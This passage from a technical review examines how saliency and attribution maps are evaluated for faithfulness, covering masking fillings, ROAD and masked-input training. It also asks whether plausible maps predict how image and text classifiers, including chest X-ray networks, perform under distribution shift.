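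Some recent work counts changed predictions instead. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) removes 5% of a text at a time and records how often the predicted class flips. Flips are easy to interpret, but counting them misses any change in the model's output that leaves the predicted class the same.

### Why a masked image is a shifted input

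A photograph with a third of its pixels blacked out is also a shifted input, so the score may fall because evidence was lost or because of the black patches. Remove-and-retrain was developed because of this ambiguity.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, argue that when a tester replaces some features and a trained network's output changes, the replacement clearly caused the change. They see a different problem. The network never learned from its training data how to respond to such an input, so its response depends largely on accidents such as its random starting weights. They imagine a network trained to judge single words as positive or negative. If the tester replaces each word with a special mask symbol, every word's importance depends on the network's output for that symbol, which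 never appeared in the sentiment data. The importance scores therefore partly reflect chance, although people expect an explanation to reflect what the network learned from data.

A network's strong reaction to black squares is weak evidence about how it will treat a new hospital's X-rays, which won't have black squares in them. The reaction may still matter to someone about to deploy that particular network, since the same accidents will affect how it treats other unfamiliar images.

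Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, measured how much the filling affects the ranking of saliency methods. They graded more than 15 methods on a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, using 11 fillings that included single colours, noise and shuffled pixels. The ranking by deletion depended heavily on the filling. The ranking by insertion was more stable, but misleadingly so, because about 80% of the score came from images far from the training data. The test therefore mainly rewarded maps that quickly made the image resemble that data. Deletion starts from the real image and earns most of its score before the image moves far from the training data, which is why *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers it. Most of the fillings weren't neutral either, since the network confidently named a class when shown an image made only of the filling.

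Picard and colleagues also proved that the best method can depend on the filling even when the score is a weighted sum. Suppose the score is 3a + b, where a and b are the brightness of two pixels, with a = 0.1 and b = 0.9. Setting a to zero changes the score by 0.3, and setting b to zero changes it by 0.9. If we instead add random noise that averages 0.5, the changes are 1.5 and 0.5. Maps of contribution, such as gradient times input, therefore do better with a zero filling, while maps of sensitivity, such as the plain gradient, do better with added noise. Some disagreement between tests is harmless because the tests measure different things.

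### Realistic fillings

One remedy is to fill the gap with plausible content from a generative model. This keeps the image familiar but may fail to remove the evidence. Picard and colleagues illustrate the problem with the well-known case of a network that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A faithful map ranks the snow first, so the tester removes it, but the generative model fills the gap with more snow. The network's "husky" score hardly falls, and the faithful map is rated poorly as a result. When the tester removes the dog instead, the model fills that gap with snow too, which adds evidence for "husky". Realistic filling is therefore least reliable for shortcuts in the background, which are among those people most want to find.

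Picard and colleagues suggest searching for an image that produces only zeros in the network's second-to-last layer, and using it as the filling. This gave a better balance between removing information and keeping the image familiar than the standard fillings did. However, the search has to be repeated for every network and isn't guaranteed to find the best image.

In text, plausible filling did badly on a different test. Hase and colleagues removed random words in five ways and measured how much accuracy the network kept. The best methods were replacing each word with the mask symbol and stopping the network from attending to the removed words. Averaging predictions over plausible replacements from a language model regularly gave accuracy more than 10 percentage points below the best method. Plausible words may do worse because they add evidence of their own.

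### Noisy filling and the shape of the hole

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found that the shape of a removed region can reveal the class. If the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture, a good map leads the tester to remove the object, and a retrained network can then infer the answer from the position of the removed region. The researchers also trained a network on only the black-and-white masks that mark the removed regions. On CIFAR-10, it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

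Their method, ROAD, makes the hole harder to see by replacing each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, plus a little noise. Each direct neighbour gets a weight of 1/6 and each diagonal one gets 1/12. In a larger hole, many of the neighbours are missing too, so the method solves for all the missing pixels together.

Noisy filling made the results much more consistent than filling with a single colour. Rong and colleagues ranked eight saliency methods twice, once by removing the most important pixels first and once by removing the least important first. The two rankings were unrelated with single-colour filling (a rank correlation of −0.01), but had a correlation of 0.61 with noisy filling. Rankings with and without retraining also agreed closely, so the researchers dropped the retraining, which cut the time to test one method from 65 minutes to 33 seconds.

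ROAD takes little compute, but it doesn't fully solve the problem. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) blurred maps before testing them, which can't add any information about the network. In most comparisons the blurring still lowered the accuracy that ROAD measured, which would normally mean that the maps had become better at finding important pixels. Averaging neighbours also turns a large hole into a smooth patch, so it could be a poor choice for a network suspected of relying on blur.

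### Training on masked inputs

Hase and colleagues recommend training networks on masked inputs as well as ordinary ones. For each training text, they add a copy with the same label but with most of its words removed at random. This raised accuracy on texts with missing words by up to 22.9 percentage points, and what replaced the missing words then made almost no difference. Accuracy on ordinary text fell by only 0.7 points on average across six datasets.

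The larger drawback is that this produces a different network. Its test results don't carry over to the original, so they are useful only if the owner switches to the new network. An owner who hasn't deployed anything yet may well be willing to do that.

Scores also fell with training on masked text. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the highest comprehensiveness a random search found was 55.8 points for ordinary networks and 31.6 for those trained on masked text. Hase and colleagues take such differences as a sign that the unfamiliarity of masked text had inflated the original scores. But a network trained on masked text may also have learned to answer from the remaining words, so that removing the important ones affects it less. Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

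Whichever remedy the tester chooses, removing the same amount of the input at random is a useful control. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) regenerates the input instead of masking it, and uses random deletions of the same size as its control.

### Higher scores on unfamiliar text

In *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) tested whether maps explain a network as well after a shift as they do on familiar data. They trained BERT on one of six collections of reviews and tested it on the same collection and on two others. They then measured the faithfulness of five attribution methods and of a random ranking of the words. Contrary to their expectation, the scores were often higher on the unfamiliar reviews.

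The table shows comprehensiveness for the network trained on Yelp's business reviews, tested on those reviews and on two sets of film reviews. Scaled attention multiplies the network's attention weights by their gradients.

| Test data | Random | DeepLIFT | Integrated Gradients | Scaled attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp (familiar) | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| SST | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
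| IMDB | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.34 |

DeepLIFT's faithfulness score rises on film reviews, but the random ranking's score rises by exactly as much, so DeepLIFT is 0.04 ahead every time. A random ranking can't become more faithful, and both scores rise only because removing any words has a larger effect on the unfamiliar reviews. Chrysostomou and Aletras therefore call the higher scores misleading. They advise trusting a method on shifted text only if it beats the random ranking, and trusting it more the further ahead it is.

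Across all the paper's datasets and methods, comprehensiveness was higher on unfamiliar reviews in 41 of 60 comparisons, but in only 21 after subtracting the random ranking's score. The random ranking sometimes scored higher than a saliency method. For a network trained on reviews of musical instruments and tested on reviews of groceries, it scored 0.27, compared with 0.22 for plain attention and 0.25 for DeepLIFT. Some increases still remained after the subtraction. Scaled attention always scored well above random, and on IMDB its lead grew from 0.08 to 0.15.

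Part of the rise may come from how they calculated the scores. They divide the fall in probability by the fall that an empty text would cause, so a less confident network gets a higher score for the same effect. Suppose removing the highlighted words always lowers the probability by 0.10, and the network gives an empty text a probability of 0.50. The score is then 0.10/0.45, or 0.22, for a familiar review the network was 95% sure of, and 0.10/0.30, or 0.33, for an unfamiliar one it was 80% sure of.

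*Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (Li, He and colleagues, 2023), a later study, mostly reports the opposite. Li, He and colleagues used the same collections but trained the networks to resist small changes in their input and to attend to the words that Integrated Gradients ranked highly. They conclude that faithfulness was higher on familiar text for every collection except Yelp. Their results support this better for sufficiency than for comprehensiveness. For the network trained on SST, the comprehensiveness of Integrated Gradients rose from 0.43 on familiar reviews to 0.58 on IMDB, while that of the random ranking fell from 0.22 to 0.19.

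The two studies tested different networks, so they don't contradict each other. Together they suggest that there is no general rule for whether maps become more or less faithful after a shift, and that a raw score on shifted data means little unless it is compared with the score of a random ranking.

### Breast scans and the choice of test

The choice of filling can also affect whether saliency methods look useful. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant lesion. They ran the deletion test with four ways of removing parts of a scan. The first two filled the removed parts with black or white, using values far outside the range of real scans. The third filled them with the darkest value in the scan, and the fourth, attention masking, excluded them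 from the transformer's computation. The table gives the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better.

| Method | Black | White | Darkest value in the scan | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

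With the black filling, no method beat random by more than 0.009, and HiResCAM was slightly worse than random. With attention masking, the best methods beat random by 0.176. Poolpol and colleagues attribute the poor separation to unnatural values and recommend attention masking. Filling with the darkest value in the scan worked nearly as well as masking, which suggests that the extreme values caused the poor separation, and that filling with a single value can be acceptable if that value appeared in the network's training data.

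Grad-CAM also benefited from explaining one chosen class, whereas raw attention maps are the same for every class. This advantage has little to do with how well it finds important regions. When the researchers averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes to make the comparison fair, its area under attention masking rose from 0.336 to 0.475, not far from random. Over the first 30% of the removal steps, Gradient Attention Rollout did slightly better than Grad-CAM, though the margin was small enough to be chance.

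The network was right on only 57% of the 116 test cases, so the ranking of the methods may not hold for other networks. The effect of the filling is better supported, since the network and the scans were the same throughout.

### High scores by a different internal route

A very high insertion score doesn't guarantee that a map explains the original prediction. In *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, Zhang and McMillan (2025) produced maps by optimising the insertion score directly. These maps scored higher than those from any ordinary method, but they looked like scattered fragments.

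To find out how the network was reaching its answer, Zhang and McMillan looked for the feature maps that supported its prediction on the intact image. They switched these off one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal most reduced the prediction's probability, until that probability had fallen by half. They then repeated the insertion test with those feature maps off. If a saliency map describes the original computation, it should lose most of its insertion score. The table gives the results for a ResNet50 on ImageNet.

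| Map | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion score left after switching off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.563 | 0.139 | 43% |
| Optimised for insertion | 0.849 | 0.207 | 82% |
| Optimised, but kept close to the original computation | 0.590 | 0.121 | 42% |

The optimised maps kept 82% of their score, so the partly filled images were activating the class mainly through other feature maps. Switching off the same number of random feature maps changed almost nothing. In another test, the researchers ran the optimisation on completely black images, and the network still predicted the requested class 97% of the time. A black image contains no evidence for any class, so the masking pattern must have produced these predictions.

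Ordinary saliency methods don't optimise the insertion score, so this failure mostly affects methods that search for the best-scoring map. Running deletion as well is a simple precaution, because the optimised maps did worse than Grad-CAM on that test. Zhang and McMillan used only plain or blurred fillings, and note that ROAD's filling might limit the problem. They also warn that their measure can rank methods but has no threshold at which a map becomes untrustworthy.

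### Changing the suspected feature directly

Someone who already suspects that a network relies on a particular feature can test this directly by changing the feature, without grading saliency maps. *Noise or Signal* (2020) tested object recognition networks on photographs with altered backgrounds and found that standard networks needed the background to classify 35% of the benchmark correctly. A saliency map might have highlighted the background in those photographs, but it couldn't have shown how often the network would fail without it. It also couldn't have shown whether the network needed the background or used it but could have classified the image from the object alone.

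Editing an image raises the problem of filling again, because a cut-out object needs a new background. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) places cut-out objects on three backgrounds: black, white, and noise with stronger coarse patterns than fine ones. If a network behaves the same way on all three, the choice of background is unlikely to explain the result.

A tag is easier to edit than a background. The tester can remove it from images that have it and add it to images that don't. A control edit of the same size shows how much of the effect comes from editing itself. DeGrave and colleagues, for example, compared swapped letters with 1,000 random patches. Suppose a tester pastes a tag onto 200 X-rays of healthy patients and 120 predictions change to "disease", while a plain grey patch in the same place changes 6. The tag's appearance then accounts for about 114 changes, or 57% of the images. Unlike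 a saliency map, this result also gives a rough forecast of the false alarms at a hospital that puts such tags on everyone's X-rays.

The test also works on images that lack the feature. When an image had no tag, Integrated Gradients attributed none of the object-and-tag network's score to the tag, but pasting one in would have changed the score.

### Querying the network many times

Bilodeau and colleagues, who proved that complete and linear methods can do no better than guessing, also proved that simply running the network often enough does work. To learn whether a feature matters near some input, the tester tries n random values of the feature and raises an alarm if the output ever changes by more than ε. This never gives a false alarm. If the feature does matter, the chance of noticing is, in the worst case,

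1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

where δ is how far the tester moves the feature, and L is a limit on how fast the output can change. With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, each run has a 40% chance of revealing the effect, and five runs have a 92% chance.

The number of model runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features. For a watermark of ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that a success rate above 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs. A tag on a real X-ray covers hundreds of pixels, so nobody could try enough combinations of their values. But a tester who already suspects the tag can treat it as one feature that is either present or absent, and then two runs per image are enough. A saliency map is most useful for helping the tester choose which feature to test.

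Querying can even identify important inputs better than attribution methods do. Hase and colleagues compared several methods at finding a few words that were enough to preserve a network's prediction, allowing each the same number of runs, typically 1,000 per text. Trying random sets of words and keeping the best one beat LIME in 9 of 10 comparisons. Random search could use the score it was meant to improve, an advantage that also made Zhang and McMillan's optimised maps misleading. But it also won on networks trained on masked text, where strange inputs should be harder to exploit.

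### When two features do the same job

Changing one feature at a time can miss a shortcut completely if another feature carries the same information. Suppose a hospital prints its name in two corners of every X-ray, and the network gives these probabilities of disease:

| | Right label present | Right label removed |
|---|---|---|
| **Left label present** | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| **Left label removed** | 0.9 | 0.2 |

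If either label is enough for the network's prediction, removing only one has no effect, so a tester who removes them separately would wrongly conclude that the network relies on neither. A deletion curve can detect this reliance because it removes features cumulatively, but only if the map ranks both labels near the top. If the network needs both labels, adding their separate effects overstates their combined effect. Removing either one lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.2, so the two effects add up to 1.4, twice the 0.7 change from removing both.

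The number of combinations grows quickly, with ten features giving 1,024, but a tester who knows the likely shift doesn't need to test them all. If the new hospital prints no labels, the tester should remove both labels together. If that changes the predictions, removing them one at a time shows whether one label was enough to produce the original predictions.

Real evidence can hide a shortcut in the same way. On an X-ray with obvious signs of disease, the network may stay confident after the tester removes the tag, because the signs in the lungs are enough to support the prediction. The same tag could still cause a false alarm on a healthy patient's X-ray, where nothing else points to the disease. The tester should therefore also add the tag to X-rays of healthy patients.

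## Whether a sensible-looking map predicts good performance after a shift

When a saliency map highlights the object in an image, people often conclude that the network relies on the object and will therefore still work when the surroundings change. *Deep Stable Learning for Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2021) uses maps in this way to support its training method, StableNet, which weights the training images to make the features inside the network statistically independent. For example, if most of the dogs in the training photographs are in water, the weights should stop the features of dogs and water from being correlated.

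The researchers trained an ordinary ResNet-18 and StableNet on such photographs and drew smoothed gradient maps. The ordinary network's maps highlighted both the dogs and the water, while StableNet's mostly highlighted the dogs. StableNet was also more accurate on new kinds of images. When one source dominated the training data, StableNet averaged 79.7% accuracy on PACS, which mixes photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, while the ordinary network averaged 72.9%. On VLCS, which combines four collections of photographs, the averages were 68.0% and 61.5%.

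The maps may correctly explain these gains, but a few maps from two networks can't show that networks with better maps generally do better after a shift. Finding out requires training many networks, scoring their maps, and testing the networks on shifted data, as Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) did in *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*. They expected, as people usually do, that networks with better maps would perform better.

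### Three tasks with a reversed shortcut

Viviano and colleagues measured performance by the AUC (area under the curve), also called the AUROC. Here it is the chance that the network scores a randomly chosen sick patient higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. If two sick patients score 0.9 and 0.4, and two healthy ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the sick patient scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. A lower value means that the network tends to score healthy patients higher than sick ones, which can happen when a shortcut's link to the disease reverses.

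The AUC depends only on the ranking, so a network can have a high AUC and still give bad yes-or-no answers. Chapagai and colleagues found an extreme case when they tested their convolutional network at Stanford. It still usually ranked patients with fluid in the lungs above patients without it, with an AUC of 0.83. But with the threshold chosen at the training hospital, it detected only 0.8% of the cases at Stanford, compared with 42.4% at the training hospital.

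In Viviano and colleagues' first task, the network had to tell whether an artificial image contained one cross or two. Every image also had a small box in a bottom corner. In training, the box was on the left for one cross and on the right for two. In the test images, the sides were swapped. The expert mask covered the crosses.

In the hospital task, the network had to recognise an enlarged heart in X-rays from two collections, PadChest and NIH. PadChest supplied 90% of the sick patients in the training data and 10% in the test data, and the proportions were reversed for healthy patients. The mask was a circle that left out the edges of the image, because earlier networks had used patients' shoulders to tell the two collections apart.

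The view task was to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, which can be taken from front to back or from back to front. In the training data, 90% of the sick patients had the same view, and in the test data, 90% had the other one. The masks were boxes that experts had drawn around signs of pneumonia.

A network that used only the hospital would have a test AUC of about 0.10. It would rank a sick patient above a healthy one only when the sick patient came from PadChest and the healthy one from NIH, which would happen in 1% of pairs (0.1 × 0.1). In another 18% of pairs, both patients would come from the same hospital and tie, and each tie counts as half a correct ranking.

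### Penalties that push a network towards the mask

The researchers trained ResNet-18 networks normally and with several methods meant to make them ignore everything outside the mask. Three of these methods add a penalty to the usual training loss:

Right for the Right Reasons: λ · Σ [ (1 − m) · ∂(log p₀ + log p₁)/∂x ]²

GradMask: λ · ‖ (1 − m) · ∂|z₀ − z₁|/∂x ‖

ActDiff: λ · ‖ h(x) − h(x̃) ‖

Here m is 1 inside the mask and 0 outside, p₀ and p₁ are the probabilities of the two classes, and z₀ and z₁ are their logits. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty.

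GradMask penalises the gradient of the logit difference with respect to every pixel outside the mask. Suppose this difference is 2a + 3b, where a is the brightness of a pixel inside the mask and b that of a pixel outside it. The penalty is then 3λ, where λ is its weight, and training can reduce it only by making the network less sensitive to b.

Right for the Right Reasons, which Ross and colleagues proposed in 2017, works similarly, but its penalty depends on the network's confidence. With two classes, the slope it penalises is (1 − 2p₁) times the slope of z₁ − z₀. The penalty is therefore zero for an image to which the network assigns both classes equal probability, however sensitive the network is to the background.

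Viviano and colleagues' own method, ActDiff, shuffles the pixels outside the mask to make a second image, then penalises differences between the activations that the two images produce late in the network. It doesn't use a saliency map. A network can keep this penalty low by computing the same features from both images.

For comparison, the researchers also trained networks only on the shuffled images and tested them on ordinary ones. A further method, adversarial training against a second network, tried to make the activations for shuffled and ordinary images impossible to tell apart. (This is different from training on images altered to mislead a classifier.)

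### What happened to the maps and the AUC

On the crosses, ordinary networks learned the position of the box and had an AUC of about 0 when that position was reversed. The penalties moved the maps away from the box and improved performance, although training with GradMask and Right for the Right Reasons was unstable and never reached the best results. Across all training runs, those whose maps had a higher IoU with the mask tended to have a higher AUC.

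The X-ray results were different. The table gives averages over ten training runs. The researchers calculated the IoU using the N highest-scoring pixels of each Integrated Gradients map, where N is the number of pixels in the mask.

| Training | Hospital task: AUC | Hospital task: IoU | View task: AUC | View task: IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Shuffled images only | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
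| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| Right for the Right Reasons | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

On the hospital task, ActDiff raised the IoU from 0.33 to 0.58, but the AUC rose by only 0.03, less than the typical variation between training runs. The networks trained on shuffled images had the highest AUC but a much lower IoU. On the view task, ActDiff raised the AUC from 0.20 to 0.68, close to the 0.76 that ordinary networks reached when view and disease were unrelated, yet its IoU fell from 0.05 to 0.02. Maps made with the plain gradient or by covering parts of the image also agreed less with the mask after ActDiff, so the drop doesn't depend on Integrated Gradients.

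Viviano and colleagues came to doubt whether saliency maps can diagnose poor generalisation. The table supports this better for the view task than for the hospital task. Across the six kinds of training, the correlation between AUC and IoU is about 0.5 on the hospital task and −0.1 on the view task. Six points are too few to distinguish either correlation from zero, but a moderate relationship on the hospital task remains possible.

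In another comparison in the paper, more sensible maps did accompany better performance. Ordinary networks had an AUC of 0.93 and an IoU of 0.42 when trained on data in which hospital and disease were unrelated, compared with 0.70 and 0.33 when the two were related. Without that shortcut, their maps also highlighted the shoulders less. For the view task, the IoU was 0.10 without the shortcut and 0.05 with it. The maps of ordinary networks therefore agreed less with the mask when there was a shortcut to learn, although the test data contained different mixes of patients in the two cases, which may explain part of the difference. The relationship between maps and performance did not hold when the researchers compared networks trained in different ways.

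### Why a good map and a good AUC can come apart

IoU with an expert mask measures a map's plausibility, so Viviano and colleagues' results don't show that the maps misdescribed the networks. Every map could have been faithful, and the networks could have used features outside the masks.

In the crosses experiment, for example, networks that trained only on shuffled images recognised the crosses well in the test, although their maps still highlighted the box. Viviano and colleagues suggest that features a network learns inside the mask can also respond to similar patterns outside it. Suppose a network scores images for "one cross" by giving 1 for one cross and 0 for two, then adding 0.3 for the edges of the box, whichever corner the box is in. Integrated Gradients with a black reference correctly attributes 0.3 to the box. But every image gets the same 0.3, so the ranking doesn't change and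 the AUC is still 1. The extra 0.3 could cause a problem only if some images had no box.

A map can also look plausible because the shortcut lies inside the mask. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, a tube that is visible on the X-ray. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) describes a test by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, in which a network trained to recognise collapsed lungs had an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without them, which include those of the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis. The drain goes into the chest, so a map that highlights it could closely match a mask of the chest.

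Other shortcuts, such as a scanner's contrast or blur, have no specific location because they affect every pixel, including those that show the disease. The direction of the X-rays is similar. Viviano and colleagues compared average images of sick and healthy patients in the view task and found strong differences in the lungs as well as the shoulders and torso. A network could therefore recognise the view from pixels inside the pneumonia boxes. No mask could prevent this, and a map of those pixels would look the same whether the network used them to detect the view or the disease.

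The measure may also be too crude for the view task. If the boxes covered a tenth of the image, randomly scattered pixels would have an IoU of about 0.05. None of the six kinds of training produced maps that agreed much with the boxes, so the fall from 0.05 to 0.02 is from very little agreement to even less. It shows that a network can improve greatly while its maps stay implausible, but it is weak evidence that better networks have worse maps.

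Viviano and colleagues point out that they used small datasets, with 5,542 training images for the hospital task and 2,696 for the view task. Their shifts were also very strong, and a 90% association would rarely reverse between real hospitals. They ask for tests in other settings before anyone concludes that map quality and generalisation are unrelated.

### Maps and performance at real hospitals

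In their X-ray study, Chapagai and colleagues tested this on a larger scale and with naturally occurring shifts. They checked how often the brightest point of a Grad-CAM map fell inside the region radiologists had marked. For the convolutional network, this happened for 48.7% of marked findings at the training hospital, 54.1% at Stanford and 32.7% in Hanoi.

Forecasts based on these figures would have been wrong both times. At Stanford, where the maps agreed more with the radiologists, the average AUC fell from 0.857 to 0.824. In Hanoi, where they agreed less, it rose from 0.829 to 0.893. (The starting values differ because the two hospitals shared different findings with the training data.) The comparison is imperfect because the mix of findings varied and the labels in Hanoi and at Stanford were more reliable than those at the training hospital. But such differences are normal when a network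 moves to a new hospital, so a forecasting method would have to work despite them.

The network's confidence predicted individual errors better than the maps did, even in Hanoi, where the maps were most informative. There, 56.6% of the convolutional network's positive findings were wrong. Keeping only the more confident half of those findings lowered the share to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated maps lowered it to 50.3%.

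Chapagai and colleagues' explanation is that a confident false alarm needs strong evidence for the disease, and that evidence lies in the chest, as it does for a correct finding. In their convolutional network, Grad-CAM keeps the positive part of the class activation map, a map whose values sum to the class score apart from a constant and a scaling factor. The map shows where in the image the evidence for the score lies, but not whether that evidence is right.

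### Whether constraining the maps improves image networks

Training a network to produce plausible maps might improve its performance after a shift, even if plausible maps don't predict good performance. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 report gains on shifted images.

Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez (2026), in *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)*, trained two networks side by side, one to recognise the class, such as a dog's breed, and the other to recognise the shortcut, such as the background. They penalised overlap between the two networks' Grad-CAM heatmaps. They tested this on Spawrious, a set of generated pictures in which each breed appears against different backgrounds in training and testing. On the hard version, accuracy for the worst combination of breed and background was 66.3%, compared with 54.9% for ordinary training.

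The gain depended heavily on the choice of overlap measure. Two of the five measures tested in full raised worst-group accuracy above 60%, while the other three gave 54.1%, 46.1% and 38.0%. Each figure is an average of only three runs, which varied a lot.

The method also needs training batches with equal numbers of every combination of class and shortcut. On Waterbirds, where land birds usually appear on land and water birds on water, one version reached a worst-group accuracy of 86% on validation data with balanced batches and 18% without them. GroupDRO, which uses balanced batches and concentrates on the worst group without constraining any maps, reached 86.0% on the test data, compared with 87.5% for the best heatmap penalty result. Ordinary training without balancing reached 23.7%, so most of the improvement over it was possible without the maps. On the hard Spawrious task, GroupDRO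 reached only 54.4%, so the penalty probably helped there.

It is less clear that the method helped by making the network use a different part of the image. It also did slightly better than GroupDRO on digits whose colour was the shortcut, with a worst-group accuracy of 67.6% against 63.8%. A digit's colour and shape occupy the same pixels, so keeping the heatmaps apart can't separate them cleanly. The penalty may have made the two networks use different features without making them use different parts of the image. The method also needs labels for the shortcut, so it can't help someone who doesn't know what the shortcut is.

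*From Attribution to Action* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces ALIGN, a method that works without such labels. It trains a second network to draw a mask for each image. With a good mask, the classifier is confident when given only the region the mask keeps and unsure when given only the rest. The classifier then learns to match its Grad-CAM heatmaps to these masks. ALIGN beat six other methods on VLCS and on Terra Incognita, a set of wildlife photographs, with both familiar data and data from new sources.

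Hong and colleagues argue that the quality of the mask is crucial. They prove that if only the background changes, a network that ignores the background changes its output less than one that uses it. They also show that a mask which cuts off part of the object can lower accuracy on familiar data, because the network loses useful evidence. The argument depends on the object staying the same and keeping the same relationship to the label, so it wouldn't apply to a new scanner that changed how the object looked.

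Learning the masks from the classifier can also reinforce a shortcut. If a copyright tag is enough to identify horses in the training photographs, a mask that keeps the tag will satisfy the training objective, and the classifier will then learn to match its heatmap to the tag. The gains on VLCS and Terra Incognita suggest that this wasn't a serious problem there, but it could be for a network that has already learned a strong shortcut.

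Other results are mixed. In *Divisive Decisions*, Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025) added constraints on the heatmap for the wrong class to networks whose heatmaps already had to match regions that people considered important. For fake faces, many of them from generators not used in training, two of the three variants raised the AUC from 0.602 to 0.651. For attacks on iris scanners, the best variant raised it from 0.786 to 0.790, far less than the variation between runs. For chest X-rays without a deliberate shift, all three variants lowered it slightly. These figures measure the benefit of the extra constraints, not of the original one.

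*Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) reports good results for most, but not all, pairs of training and test sources in VLCS. The paper suggests that maps of cluttered scenes may be too noisy to guide training, and that a network forced to keep its explanations consistent may adapt poorly when the useful features differ between sources. Similarly, *MedSAM-based lung masking for multi-label chest X-ray classification* (2025) found that the value of removing the background altogether, by masking out everything except the lungs, depended on the network and the task, even without a shift.

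### Improvement without greater reliance on plausible words

These image studies mostly measured whether accuracy improved and relied on the constrained maps themselves to explain why. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, checked this kind of explanation with other attribution methods. They trained a language network to tell positive from negative sentences in film reviews, with a penalty for attributions that didn't match the words people had marked as evidence. They then tested it on four other collections of reviews.

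The table compares ordinary training with training that adds either a mild penalty on the top layer's attention weights or a strict penalty on attention rollout, which combines attention from all the layers. Plausibility is the percentage chance that a marked word in familiar text scores higher than an unmarked one. The researchers used DecompX, an attribution method, only for checking. The last four columns give F1, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 100.

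| Training | Plausibility of the penalised attributions | Plausibility with DecompX | Movies | Yelp | IMDB | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 35.6 (top layer), 27.9 (rollout) | 57.5 | 91.0 | 94.4 | 91.2 | 83.9 |
| Mild penalty, top layer | 78.6 | 57.8 | 93.1 | 95.1 | 91.9 | 84.1 |
| Strict penalty, rollout | 89.1 | 81.3 | 89.6 | 92.4 | 89.2 | 81.4 |

With the mild penalty, the attention weights became far more plausible and performance on the new reviews improved a little, partly because fewer training runs did very badly on them. The plausibility of DecompX's scores hardly changed, although DecompX should have scored the marked words higher if the network had improved by relying more on them. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the network satisfied the penalty by changing its top layer while the lower layers kept using other words.

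The strict penalty changed what the network relied on, as far as DecompX can show, but performance fell on all four collections. A network may need words that people wouldn't mark, and forcing it to ignore them can lower its performance. The study covers one language network and one task, so strict constraints may do less harm on other tasks.

Image networks can also satisfy a penalty on their maps without using the highlighted region. Piland and colleagues deliberately trained networks to highlight the edges of the image, where a face or signs of disease were unlikely to appear. Most of the heatmaps for the correct class moved to the edges, and earlier work had shown that such training doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy. A penalty can therefore also produce a sensible-looking map that doesn't show what the network uses. Anyone who trains a network this way should check it with a method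 that the penalty didn't target, or by editing the image.

### Choosing a network without shifted data

Viviano and colleagues' best results also depended on information that many people won't have. They chose the strength of each penalty using validation images in which the shortcut was reversed. In a further experiment, the validation images had the same shortcut as the training images. The researchers couldn't use them to find which strength would work after the shift, so they set the strength (λ) to 1 for every penalty.

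On the view task, ActDiff's test AUC was then 0.33, slightly below the 0.37 of ordinary networks. Its AUC on the validation images was 0.83, so the owner would not have seen the failure there. Results were better on the hospital task, where GradMask reached 0.74 and training on shuffled images reached 0.78, compared with 0.64 for ordinary training.

The penalties could also hurt performance when there was no shift. When hospital and disease were unrelated, ActDiff lowered the AUC from 0.93 to 0.63. Allowing much weaker penalties brought it back to 0.93, but on the view task the AUC stayed at 0.61, compared with 0.76 for ordinary training.

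Ferreira and colleagues looked for a way to pick the best language network using only familiar text. They found that neither a network's accuracy on that text nor the plausibility of its attributions there predicted its performance on new reviews. Plausibility measured on the new reviews didn't predict it either.

Viviano and colleagues recommend taking validation images from a different environment, which doesn't require knowing what the shortcut is. But someone with labelled images from another hospital can measure each network's performance on them instead of guessing it from the maps.

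## Whether maps show the goals of agents or the reasoning of transformers

A saliency map of an X-ray classifier supports at most the claim that the network's score depends on some part of the image. People who study game-playing agents and language models often use the same kind of map to conclude that an agent is aiming at something, or that a model reasoned from one part of a picture to its answer. Those broader conclusions need more evidence, because many goals and lines of reasoning can depend on the same pixels.

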